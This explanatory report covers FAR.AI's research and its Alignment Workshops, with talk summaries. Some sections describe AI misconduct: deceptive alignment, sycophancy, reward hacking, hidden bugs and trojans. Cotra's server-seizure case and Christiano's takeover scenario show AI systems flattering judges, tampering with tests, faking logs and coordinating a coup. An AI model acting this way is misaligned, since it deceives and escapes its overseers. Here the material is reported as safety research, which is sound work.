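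A newer preprint on chatbots, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), describes its findings as in line with those of Howe and colleagues. It compares how much computing an attacker needs against three sizes of one of the same model families, and reports that larger size helps more against some kinds of attack than others. Because it tests only three sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters, it doesn't settle whether defence eventually wins.

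Two of the tasks in the ICML paper come fairly close to the original worry. In both, a model uses human preference data to judge answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, much as the helper does in reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the attacker is still an outsider who edits the input, and no main system trains against these judges. The paper also compares attack with defence, while the essay called for comparing robustness with capability.

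FAR.AI's later paper, Obfuscation Atlas, studies a more direct version of the problem, training against deception detectors. It received an honourable mention at ICML 2026.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Predicting text is another stand-in for what developers want from a language model. People often write false things, so a model that predicts text very well will sometimes repeat them. The alignment worry is that a larger model could do worse on some tasks, and that building an even larger one wouldn't help.

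People in alignment had worried for years about stand-in objectives in general. Researchers could measure part of the problem by looking for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Some examples were already known, including TruthfulQA, a 2022 set of questions that invite common misconceptions, on which larger models gave fewer true answers.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find more examples of inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), published in the journal TMLR, describes the contest and its results. It offered one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each, and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 each. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an explanation of why the task mattered, and results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on unreleased models from Anthropic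 and DeepMind, so an entrant couldn't win by finding a quirk of one company's models. Paid workers also checked the answers and agreed with them at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

All 11 winning tasks got third prizes rather than larger ones, mainly because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. One is that memorised text can override instructions. When asked to write "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" but end it with "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder" anyway. Another is that models imitate human mistakes. When told that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he has no dog, larger models tended to reject the valid conclusion that he has no pet.

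A third cause is an easier task hidden inside the real one. When asked to complete "A beagle is not a type of...", larger models tended to choose "dog", apparently because they matched beagles to dogs and missed the "not". The last cause is misleading examples. One task showed models several bets in which every good bet happened to win and every bad one lost, then asked about a bad bet that won. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its result.

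Some of these results are more reliable than others. In the task about John's pet, the correct answer to every question was "Yes", an imbalance that McKenzie and colleagues point out. A model that shifted towards saying "No" would fall from a perfect score to zero, so the large drop in accuracy could partly reflect a bias towards that word.

Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google soon found that many of the trends reverse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they ran the tasks on the company's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance on six of the 11 tasks fell and then recovered, forming a U shape. Performance improved steadily on one task and kept getting worse on four.

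| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Performance as PaLM grew |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides instructions | Memo Trap, Resisting Correction | Fell, then recovered |
| | Redefine, Prompt Injection | Got worse |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Modus Tollens | Fell, then recovered |
| An easier task hidden in the real one | NeQA, Sig Figs | Fell, then recovered |
| | Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown | Got worse |
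| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Fell, then recovered |
| | Repetitive Algebra | Improved |

Wei and colleagues speculate that hidden easy tasks explain the U shape, though they didn't test this directly. In their account, a small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium one does the easy task and so gets the real one confidently wrong, and a large one can do the real task. They also found that one worked example in the prompt turned the four remaining declines into U shapes or flat lines.

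Some of these curves recovered only partly. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and NeQA. GPT-4, which came out after the contest, also had mixed results. It was nearly perfect on the question about John's pet and on Repetitive Algebra, but worse than chance on Memo Trap.

FAR.AI took the reversals as good news. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), its review of its own work, reports that "fortunately" the team found only limited examples of inverse scaling, many of which turned out to be U-shaped. This optimism seems right about the simple worry that larger models would keep getting worse at many important things. The contest had a decent chance of revealing such a pattern, but the examples it turned up were mostly puzzles.

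McKenzie and colleagues concluded that nobody can safely extrapolate these trends in either direction. In the Prompt Injection task, models had to copy text without obeying any commands inside it. Performance improved with model size up to a point and then got worse, apparently because better models are also better at following the commands they were supposed to ignore.

The paper then connects this to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well in training but pursues a different goal elsewhere. A small model that can't tell whether anyone is monitoring it can't behave differently when nobody is, but a more capable model might. Models' behaviour could therefore seem to improve with size until they became dangerous. The reasoning is plausible, but it is an analogy. None of the 11 tasks tests for deception, and McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had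 not yet discovered this pattern.

The contest's design made such a test unlikely. Every question needed an answer that ordinary people could confirm, which is a sensible rule for a fair contest. But questions like these can't catch failures that human overseers wouldn't notice, which are the ones that worry alignment researchers most.

The idea has outlasted most of the original results. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies it to the computation a model uses while answering, and presents tasks on which more computation makes the answers worse. It also keeps the link to alignment, arguing that training may inadvertently reward models for using extra computation badly. This concern is more current than the size of GPT-3, since developers now rely heavily on models that reason at length before replying.

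Another preprint, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), reports that larger models, up to 405 billion parameters, do worse than smaller ones in the same family on 115 questions from standard tests. These made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the questions, depending on the test. The preprint describes the effect on them as very large, but some of that size probably comes from selecting questions on which larger models did worse. The original tasks are also used for teaching. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October 2026, still explains inverse scaling with the example of the lucky bet.

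### Planning in Sokoban

The Sokoban work is closest to the idea of the learned optimiser, which developed on the alignment forums. Hubinger and four co-authors described it in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which they also published as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum.

An optimiser, in their sense, is anything that searches through possibilities for ones that score well by some standard. Training is an optimiser, because it searches through possible networks for one that performs well. The best network it can find may be an optimiser too, searching through possible actions for those that serve some goal of its own. Forum writers call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its goal may differ from the one its designers trained for, as long as both goals lead to the same actions during training.

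Suppose designers train a robot to reach the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green door at the exit. The robot might learn to look for green doors instead. Its behaviour would look perfect in training, but in a building with a green door somewhere else, it would navigate competently to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The more worrying version is deceptive alignment, the possibility McKenzie and colleagues raised, in which a system understands it is in training and behaves well to keep its own goal intact.

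In 2019, this was mostly an argument about what training *could* produce. Researchers could separately study whether real networks plan at all or just react to their inputs with a huge number of learned habits. According to *2023 Alignment Research Updates*, FAR.AI did its early work on planning partly because a system that has learned to plan might take capable but misaligned actions in situations unlike its training.

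*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, preprint, July 2024) studied a network that carries information forward from each step to the next. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible. The game is a good test of planning because a player who only reacts to the current position will often get stuck. The paper replaced the question of whether training can produce dangerous optimisers with the questions of whether this network stores a plan and how far ahead the plan goes.

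The evidence that the network plans is quite good. Taufeeque and colleagues found a representation inside it that predicts its moves about 50 steps in advance. They describe this representation as causal, meaning it influences what the network does. The plan also gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level, as one would expect if the network were working out what to do.

The researchers also noticed that the network often walks in circles at the start of a level. Each step gives it another round of computation before it has to make a push it can't undo. The researchers showed that training rewards this pacing. The network learned to do something rather like stopping to think because this helped it win, though nobody designed it to. The researchers then used what they had learned to extend the network to much larger puzzles than those it had trained on.

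A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described how the planning works. Part of the network's memory is laid out like a map of the level, with separate layers for the directions a box can move. A high value at a square means that a box there will get pushed in that layer's direction. The network builds a route by extending these high values forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it puts negative values where there are obstacles. The connections that extend the route encode how each action changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of how the game works, which its designers hadn't given it.

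The researchers describe this account as partial, but it is unusually concrete for work on the inside of a neural network. It also makes the forum idea much more credible in one respect, because it shows that ordinary training can produce a network that plans, even with no planning procedure built in.

It is less clear whether this network counts as a learned optimiser. It builds routes by extending them square by square from both ends. Someone could reasonably call that a search for a good plan, or could say that real optimisation means generating alternatives and comparing them against a goal. Both papers' abstracts describe planning and never mention learned optimisers. This probably makes the work easier for other researchers to accept, since they can check whether a network stores its future moves without first agreeing on what an optimiser is.

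But the restatement leaves out the goal, the part that made the idea frightening. In Sokoban, the designers want the boxes on the targets, and the network's plans seem to put them there. The game has no second goal for the network to have learned by mistake, and nobody for it to deceive. Its success on larger puzzles shows that planning ability can carry over to unfamiliar situations. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the ability carry over while the intended goal does not, and the Sokoban experiments weren't set up to look for this. FAR.AI calls the network a "model organism" for learned planning, as fruit flies are for genetics. The Sokoban papers have shown how this simple network plans, but a study of misaligned goals would need a different model organism.

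## How do the Alignment Workshops work, and who attends?

The Alignment Workshop is a one- or two-day meeting where researchers hear short talks about AI safety and spend much of the remaining time talking to each other. Unlike workshops at machine learning conferences, it isn't built around submitted papers. People who want to attend send FAR.AI a description of themselves, and FAR.AI decides whom to invite.

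### Who started the series

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University, rather than FAR.AI, organised the first Alignment Workshop, in San Francisco in February 2023. FAR.AI includes it in *Past Events*, under a line about the events it "hosts and delivers", which could suggest that FAR.AI ran it. But in *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, its page about the meeting, FAR.AI credits researchers from companies and universities and claims no role for itself. Ethan Perez, one of FAR.AI's founders, gave a short talk there, but there is no sign that FAR.AI helped to organise it.

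At that first meeting, people who already worked on alignment gave nearly all the long talks. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke first. Only one of the seven main speakers, Jacob Steinhardt, was a professor. Most of the other professors on the programme gave lightning talks, which last a few minutes.

FAR.AI took over as host for the second workshop, in New Orleans that December. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports that Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, said in his opening remarks that the workshop aimed to connect different approaches to AI risk and concentrate on concrete research directions. Eight of the lightning speakers from San Francisco spoke again in New Orleans.

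These are all the workshops so far, with attendance as FAR.AI reports it:

| Workshop | Dates | Linked conference | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | None | 80 |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | ICML | 129 |
| Bay Area (Santa Cruz) | 24–25 October 2024 | None | 160 |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | ICLR | Over 150 |
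| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | NeurIPS | Over 300 |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | None | Over 200 |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | ICML | Nearly 200 |

Attendance doubled between the two workshops before NeurIPS and rose by about half between the two linked to ICML. Both 2026 workshops were smaller than the San Diego workshop, but that may only be because NeurIPS brings more people to town.

The eight attendance figures add up to nearly 1,400, but many people came more than once. The safety researcher Stephen Casper spoke at all seven workshops that FAR.AI hosted, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield appeared on stage at five. FAR.AI doesn't appear to publish the number of different people who have attended, which would be a better measure of the series' reach.

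FAR.AI had planned to increase the series from two workshops a year to three. But in late November 2026, its *Events* page listed no Alignment Workshop between Seoul and the one due in San Francisco on 24–25 April 2027, which left the total for 2026 at two.

### Getting people to come

Five of the eight workshops took place just before or alongside a big machine learning conference in the same city. An academic who is already flying to Vienna for ICML can attend for the price of an extra night or so, and doesn't have to ask her department to approve a separate trip. This scheduling is probably the most useful thing FAR.AI does to reach people outside the safety field.

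FAR.AI has also held less formal events for more people alongside the workshops. Over 500 guests came to an evening social in New Orleans, more than three times the number at the workshop. Tan (2024) reports in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* that about 250 researchers came to an open social in Vienna. Nearly 100 people joined an informal "unconference" the next day, with 18 lightning talks and five discussion sessions. The socials allowed researchers who wouldn't spend a whole day on alignment to spend an evening with people who work on it.

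The other three workshops took place near organizations that build and test the most advanced models. San Francisco and Santa Cruz are close to OpenAI and Anthropic. London is home to Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. FAR.AI lists 34 speakers for the London workshop, 11 of them from these two organizations.

Everyone needs an invitation to attend. People who would like one fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, describing their experience, their research, their interest in alignment, and the questions they hope to make progress on. The form warns them not to expect a reply. FAR.AI strongly prefers that they include a link to their Google Scholar profile, which lists a researcher's papers and citations. The profile makes it easy to recognise an accomplished machine learning researcher who has never written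 about safety, but the preference for one puts people without publications at a disadvantage.

Applicants also state whether they currently do AI safety research and what stops them from doing more. The answers presumably help FAR.AI choose a good mix of people and introduce them to each other. They would also show how many participants are newcomers, which matters because the strategy is to draw in outsiders, but FAR.AI doesn't seem to have published the totals.

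*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a blog post by someone who attended in London, gives the clearest evidence of how selective FAR.AI is. It estimates that FAR.AI invited about 15% of the applicants from the author's Cambridge fellowship for people entering AI safety. Well-known professors probably have a much better chance than these trainees.

A programme committee helps with most of the workshops. FAR.AI doesn't say what the committee does, but such committees usually help to choose speakers and topics. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists Gleave and four outsiders as committee members: one researcher each from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Collective Intelligence Project (a nonprofit), and one who worked at both Anthropic and the University of Toronto. Three of the four also appear in the programmes or recordings of earlier workshops, so FAR.AI seems to recruit committee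 members from people it already knows.

The event page for *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, by contrast, lists a committee of two assistant professors, one at KAIST in South Korea and one at Fudan University in Shanghai. Academics in the region are more likely to know which of their colleagues are worth inviting, and an invitation may be taken more seriously if a local professor backs it.

The form and the workshop pages don't list a ticket price or mention help with travel, so it is hard to tell how much cost keeps people away, especially from the three workshops without a conference nearby.

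### Talks and meetings

The workshops fit many talks into a short time. The New Orleans programme had a keynote, 12 main presentations and 25 lightning talks over two days. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes more than 40 presentations in one day, including 20 five-minute lightning talks, plus office hours. The main talks introduce a research area, such as interpretability or methods for supervising AI on hard tasks, and the lightning talks let many more people present their own work.

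The New Orleans and Singapore workshops had about one talk for every four attendees, so an academic had a fair chance of speaking. The chance was lower in London, which had about one listed speaker for every six attendees. To prepare even a five-minute talk, academics have to work out how their own research relates to alignment.

Smaller discussions let attendees argue about a subject in more depth. According to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), evening sessions in Santa Cruz covered whether the field's current mix of safety work was sufficient and why SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had failed. The San Diego workshop had breakout discussions and time for one-to-one conversations.

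The newcomer in London found these conversations more valuable than the talks. Before the workshop began, other participants were sending the newcomer invitations through Swapcard, an app that lists attendees and lets them book meetings. The newcomer had three or four scheduled meetings a day, and many more conversations over coffee and meals.

The author was working on machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something, such as how to produce a dangerous substance. A model may stop giving the dangerous answer but still hold the knowledge, and testing only its answers can't distinguish this from real forgetting. The author therefore wanted to look inside the model, and asked many attendees why researchers mostly study activations, the values a network computes for each input, rather than weights, the numbers fixed by training.

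Some preferred activations, and others saw drawbacks to both methods. Several asked what exactly the author was trying to find out, which was more useful than a direct answer. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who had thought about the problem for longer and criticised the project much as a reviewer would a paper. During a coffee break, another researcher suggested collaborating after the fellowship.

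This is a plausible account of how the format should work. The short talks gave the author a quick survey of the field, and the app and long breaks helped them find an expert they might not have found alone. The author also thought strict selection made people friendlier, because everyone assumed the others were worth talking to.

But this was one person, who had already decided to move into AI safety from physics and industry. A professor with her own lab and no particular interest in alignment might experience the two days very differently. The testimonials on FAR.AI's *Events* page don't show how someone like her would find the workshop. Four of the five come from people who have spoken at one, two of whom have also served on a programme committee. The fifth comes from someone at Schmidt Sciences, one of FAR.AI's funders.

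### What stays private

The recent workshops are off the record by default. The rule on FAR.AI's page for *London Alignment Workshop* covers every conversation at the venue and every message on the event's platforms. A journalist can report a conversation only if the other person clearly agrees, but speakers in the main room can put their talks on the record. Journalists can walk around freely but must wear press badges. Anyone who breaks the rules may be removed or face restrictions on coming back.

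This probably matters most to people from AI companies, who could otherwise get into trouble for discussing a weakness in their employer's model. It may also help academics who want to try out a half-formed idea, or say they don't find the case for alignment convincing, without their remarks being made public.

FAR.AI puts many of the talks on its website and on YouTube, so people who weren't invited can watch them. It also publishes a written summary, usually two to eight weeks after the event. The San Diego page has 32 recordings, one for nearly every solo talk in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). It doesn't include the interview with a former White House adviser, the panel of funders, or the closing session with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. FAR.AI may have left these out for privacy, but without them outsiders can judge the lectures much better than the discussions.

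Participants can sign up for a newsletter and ask for an invitation to a later event. They can also let FAR.AI share their details with partner organisations that may have opportunities for them, so the workshop can introduce them to jobs, grants or fellowships elsewhere.

### Who speaks

FAR.AI says workshop participants come from companies, universities, nonprofits and governments, but doesn't say how many come from each. The rough count of speakers below uses the recorded talks in *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* and the people named in FAR.AI's summaries of the San Diego and London workshops. It leaves out the San Diego funders, whom FAR.AI doesn't name.

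| Main employer | New Orleans, December 2023 | San Diego, December 2025 | London, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic institutes | 21 (60%) | 17 (46%) | 12 (35%) |
| Companies | 8 (23%) | 10 (27%) | 9 (26%) |
| Governments | 0 | 4 (11%) | 5 (15%) |
| Nonprofits | 6 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (24%) |
| Total | 35 | 37 | 34 |

Each speaker counts once. The New Orleans list has no affiliations, so that column is an estimate based on where speakers worked at the time. Several speakers worked at both a university and a company, and classifying them differently would move the shares by a few percentage points.

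Academics fell from a clear majority of the speakers to about a third. Location explains some of the drop, because London has many people from DeepMind and UK AISI. But the university share also fell between the New Orleans and San Diego workshops, which were both held just before NeurIPS. Governments account for much of the change. None of the listed New Orleans speakers came from government, while *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) names three from UK AISI and two from the EU's AI Office.

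The speakers may not be representative of everyone who attends, however. Tan mentions people from government agencies among the New Orleans participants, but none of them is on the speaker list. Academics could also make up a much larger share of the audience than of the speakers, particularly when a workshop is held alongside a big conference. FAR.AI could easily check this, because everyone who fills in the form gives the type of institution they work for.

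FAR.AI's most direct attempt to recruit academics now happens outside the Alignment Workshops. It scheduled the one-day *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* for 28 September 2026 with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local group that promotes AI safety research. The event was for professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students from Harvard, MIT and other universities. Its aims included showing them concrete research problems and building a lasting supply of safety researchers. CAIRD concentrates on introducing people to the field, while the Alignment Workshops also bring together the increasingly varied group already in it.

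### What the workshops cost

The only funding figure for a single workshop is the $166,500 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for New Orleans, or about $1,100 for each of the 149 participants. The grant was "to support" the workshop and may not have covered all of its costs. Participants or their employers may have paid for their own flights and hotels.

Later money for events came in large grants over two years, which can't be divided up by workshop. FAR.AI spent $1.96 million on events and workshops in 2024, when 289 people attended the workshops in Vienna and Santa Cruz. That would be nearly $6,800 per attendee if all of it had gone to those two workshops, but the true figure must be well below that because FAR.AI also ran other events that year.

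### The International Dialogue on AI Safety

Two months before New Orleans, in October 2023, FAR.AI helped run a much smaller meeting for senior scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI organised and facilitated the event with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosted it at its country house near Oxford.

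The Alignment Workshops leave people free to disagree, but this meeting was supposed to produce something governments could use. Shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, the scientists agreed on a joint statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They warned that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity within decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, require independent audits of the most advanced ones, and set "red lines" that would require developers to immediately shut down any system that crossed them. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

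Nineteen people signed the statement, including Gleave and leading scientists from China, North America and Britain. The meeting was the first in the series that the Safe AI Forum now runs. Bengio and five other professors who signed also gave talks at the Alignment Workshop in New Orleans that December.

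## Which alignment problems did the workshops present, and in what terms?

At the first Alignment Workshop, most of the main speakers tried to persuade machine learning researchers that alignment was a real problem. By 2026 the speakers mostly took that for granted and talked about how to test and control models already in use. The transcripts from San Francisco show how speakers reworded arguments from the forums for an audience that didn't read those forums.

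### San Francisco: making the case

In his *Opening Remarks* (2023), Ilya Sutskever described two fields with related questions that had barely interacted until recently. Alignment thinkers had asked what would happen if an AI could do science and engineering, without worrying about what existing computers could do. Machine learning researchers had lived through the "AI winter", when computers were too slow for neural networks to do much, and had learned to expect slow progress. Sutskever thought this pessimism was no longer useful by the late 2010s. He wanted to make the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) mainstream in machine learning by "focusing on the basics".

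This account is slightly too favorable to the alignment side. Some academics probably did dismiss alignment out of habit, but others had a better reason to dismiss it, because it offered few experiments that could prove anyone wrong.

Sutskever then argued that alignment gets harder as training methods change. People who label recordings to train a speech recogniser understand what they are teaching it, but nobody knows exactly what a model learns from a large amount of internet text. Reinforcement learning adds creativity. The program AlphaZero, for example, found a new way to play a game that people had studied for centuries. A creative system acting in the real world could find solutions its designers never wanted. He introduced deceptive alignment with a joke about an AI that really wants to be a YouTuber but does well in training and becomes a doctor.

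In *Aligning Massive Models*, Jacob Steinhardt (2023) connected these worries to existing systems. He started with a traffic simulator that civil engineers use, in which researchers trained a self-driving car to maximise the average speed of all the cars on the road. The car learned to merge smoothly when it had a small neural network, but with a larger one it learned to block the on-ramp. This let the cars already on the highway go very fast, and one stationary car hardly affected the average.

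The example illustrates two of his main ideas. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose, and emergence means that a behaviour appears only once a model is large enough. He also found both in language models. Models above about 10 billion parameters tended to tell users what the users already believed, and they gave less accurate factual answers to people who seemed less educated.

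He then discussed systems that didn't exist yet, such as a personal assistant that makes long-term plans and can run its own code. He defined deception as a misleading output that earns a model more reward than it would have got without the mistake. This let him discuss deception without claiming that models have intentions, which the audience could have disputed at length.

### How Cotra restated a forum argument

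Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had made a much more alarming case in a long 2022 forum post, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. It argues that AI systems would more likely than not take over if three assumptions held: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, existing training methods are enough to produce models capable of advanced science, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra didn't necessarily believe the first and third assumptions, but used them to work out what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover.

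Her San Francisco talk, *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* (2023), uses the same reasoning but starts and ends somewhere else:

| Step | Forum post, 2022 | Workshop talk, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to automate science | Researchers want measurements that show whether a model is safe |
| The model understands its situation | Alex can reason about its training and its designers' psychology | Chatbots show early signs of this, and training encourages more of it because it helps them make better predictions |
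| It behaves well for strategic reasons | Alex always appears safe, but secretly manipulates people when that earns more reward | While people are in control, a model that wants reward will mostly be helpful |
| Human control slips | Many copies of Alex transform the world, then seize power | The best way to get reward may abruptly change, for example to seizing the model's own servers |
| Conclusion | Under the three assumptions, takeover is more likely than not | Good results on safety tests may have a sinister explanation |

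Cotra called the second step situational awareness, and described it as limited in early 2023. Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, could search for itself online and recognise someone who had tweeted about it. But models couldn't reliably write even the code to connect to themselves through OpenAI's software.

Most of the talk was about hypothetical safety measurements. In the first, developers count how many carefully checked examples a model needs before it stops a behavior such as flattering users. A model with 10 billion parameters might need tens of thousands, one with 100 billion might need 1,000, and one with 10 trillion might need about three. This could mean that larger models are naturally inclined to be safe, or just that they work out more quickly what their testers want to see and would behave differently once nobody could retrain them.

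Another measurement uses ten levels of code review, from a quick glance to a very thorough inspection by an expert. Developers train a model not to hide bugs that a level-three reviewer would catch, and find that it also avoids bugs that only a level-nine reviewer would catch. The model may have learned to act as if someone is always watching. But it may have worked out that level ten is the best its developers can do, and avoid only the bugs that level ten would catch. (Cotra also had a version in which developers train a model not to manipulate users and then check whether it stops hiding bugs.)

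Cotra drew these graphs herself, without experimental results, and told the audience she didn't know whether real models would produce them. Her talk still gave experimentalists a problem to work on, because two explanations predict the same curve and someone needs to design a test that can tell them apart. Readers of the forum post have to follow a long story and judge whether it is likely, which is a much stranger task for a machine learning professor.

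One audience member doubted that the second case was so bad, since the model's code would pass the best review people could give it. Cotra agreed that this would be less of a problem if people asked only for work they could check, but she worried that competition would push companies to ask for more.

### Takeover, and problems to work on now

The talk left out the race between companies and the odds of disaster, and the organisers gave the takeover argument to the next speaker. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, warned that his talk would be "completely non-technical" and towards "the crazier end".

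Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Because people no longer understand the details, they train these systems on results. A system could then earn reward by flattering its judges, tampering with the tests of its code, or faking the logs people would use to investigate. When people catch and penalise this, the system may learn to behave well, or to misbehave only when it won't get caught. He didn't know which was more likely.

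One misbehaving system wouldn't matter much, since the others could stop it or alert people. But if the most capable systems all had the same flaw, each would have reason to join a takeover once it expected the others to join, as in a human coup. A war or some other shock could trigger such a takeover.

Somebody pointed out that a failure of the power grid could already kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano answered that the striking part of his claim was that AI systems might *want* to take over, not that people would depend on machines. He put the plausibility of his conclusions at "tens of percent" and expected that, if the problem was real, researchers would probably be able to demonstrate it in a laboratory first. His talk offered very little evidence, as he more or less admitted, but sceptics could at least check that last prediction.

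The next day, in *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, listed problems that researchers could study immediately. One was trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For example, a self-driving system might read stop signs perfectly until somebody puts a sticky note on one in a particular place. Hendrycks called trojans a "microcosm" of the worry that an AI might hide its intentions until it could act on them. If researchers can't find a trigger that a person planted, they are unlikely to find one that a very capable AI has hidden.

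He also warned against passing off ordinary progress as safety research. A more accurate model produces more true statements, so researchers could call almost any improvement in accuracy "truthfulness". He wanted them to show that a method improved safety more than general ability. The warning was useful because the meeting wanted academics to see their work as relevant to alignment.

### Which arguments did researchers like?

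In late 2022, shortly before the San Francisco workshop, Vael Gates and a colleague ran a pilot survey on how machine learning researchers react to introductions to AI safety. They contacted randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. About 28 people went through the same eight essays and talks in a set order and rated on seven-point scales how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

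Steinhardt's series of blog posts about how AI systems change qualitatively as they grow ranked first. Gates's own talk, which drew on interviews with 97 researchers, and Sam Bowman's essay for people who work on language models came next. Christiano and Cotra ranked near the bottom, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for material by AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk.

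Gates and the colleague concluded that material popular among people already worried about AI may not work well for machine learning researchers, and that the field needed more short technical introductions. Forum readers objected that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and never claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so participants may have liked them because they had little to disagree with. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would read the posts and carry on as before. Gates accepted that the readings differed in content as well as style.

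Status is another possible explanation. Steinhardt is a machine learning professor, and an argument might seem deep coming from him but speculative coming from a stranger. A commenter suggested testing this by swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status was probably important but doubted there would be money or access to researchers for such a test.

Gates's own talk partly answers both objections, since it is about alignment and existential risk throughout, and Gates isn't an AI researcher. But the participants knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have made them more generous. Gates thought this made little difference, because they had freely criticised the talk in their written comments.

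The survey's biggest weakness is that nobody asked the participants whether a reading had changed their minds. With 28 people and one fixed reading order, it is decent evidence that this audience preferred technical material to philosophy, but no evidence about which material would get someone to work on alignment.

There doesn't seem to be any record that the survey shaped the workshops' programmes, though Gates later worked on the workshops. The San Francisco organisers invited Steinhardt, but also Cotra and Christiano. Joe Carlsmith also spoke in San Diego in 2025, giving a short version of a talk about how human-like an aligned AI should be.

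### How the programmes changed

The table below sorts the main talks at four workshops by their principal subject. It leaves out panels, interviews and lightning talks. For New Orleans, it covers the 10 of 13 main talks that Tan describes. FAR.AI's account of Seoul doesn't separate main talks from short ones, so the Seoul column includes all 16 individual talks in that account.

| Principal subject | San Francisco, February 2023 | New Orleans, December 2023 | San Diego, December 2025 | Seoul, July 2026 |
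|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat arguments: why AI may become dangerous | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Oversight: supervising AI and checking its work | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation: measuring what models can and will do | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other: new designs, training methods, surveys of the field | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
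| Total | 7 | 10 | 14 | 16 |

Many talks could go in more than one row. Cotra's and Steinhardt's count as threat arguments, though Cotra's is also about evaluation and Steinhardt discussed oversight at length. In San Diego, Bowman presented Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work. That counts as evaluation, as do Dawn Song's talk on hacking benchmarks and Anna Gausen's on how well AI influences people. In Seoul, Chris Cundy's talk on training models against deception detectors counts as oversight, although the detectors come from interpretability. Lu Wang's talk on models that behave differently when watched and Samuel Simko's on how models behave in strategic games count as evaluation, although FAR.AI discusses Simko's under governance.

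The share of talks in the threat arguments row fell however one sorts these cases. Moving both Steinhardt's and Cotra's talks out of it would still leave two of San Francisco's seven talks there, compared with one of 16 in Seoul. The growth in evaluation talks is less certain. Without the doubtful talks just mentioned, there would be two in San Diego and four in Seoul, so only Seoul would show a clear increase.

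Still, the organisers' own headings support the same conclusion. Gleave (2023) divided the workshop into oversight, robustness, interpretability and governance in his New Orleans talk, *AGI Safety*, with no separate heading for evaluation. He spent the first half of the talk on risks, and played a video in which people looked almost like statues to show how humans might appear to an AI that runs 50 times faster than they do. In 2025, by contrast, he opened the San Diego workshop with the results of attacks on commercial models.

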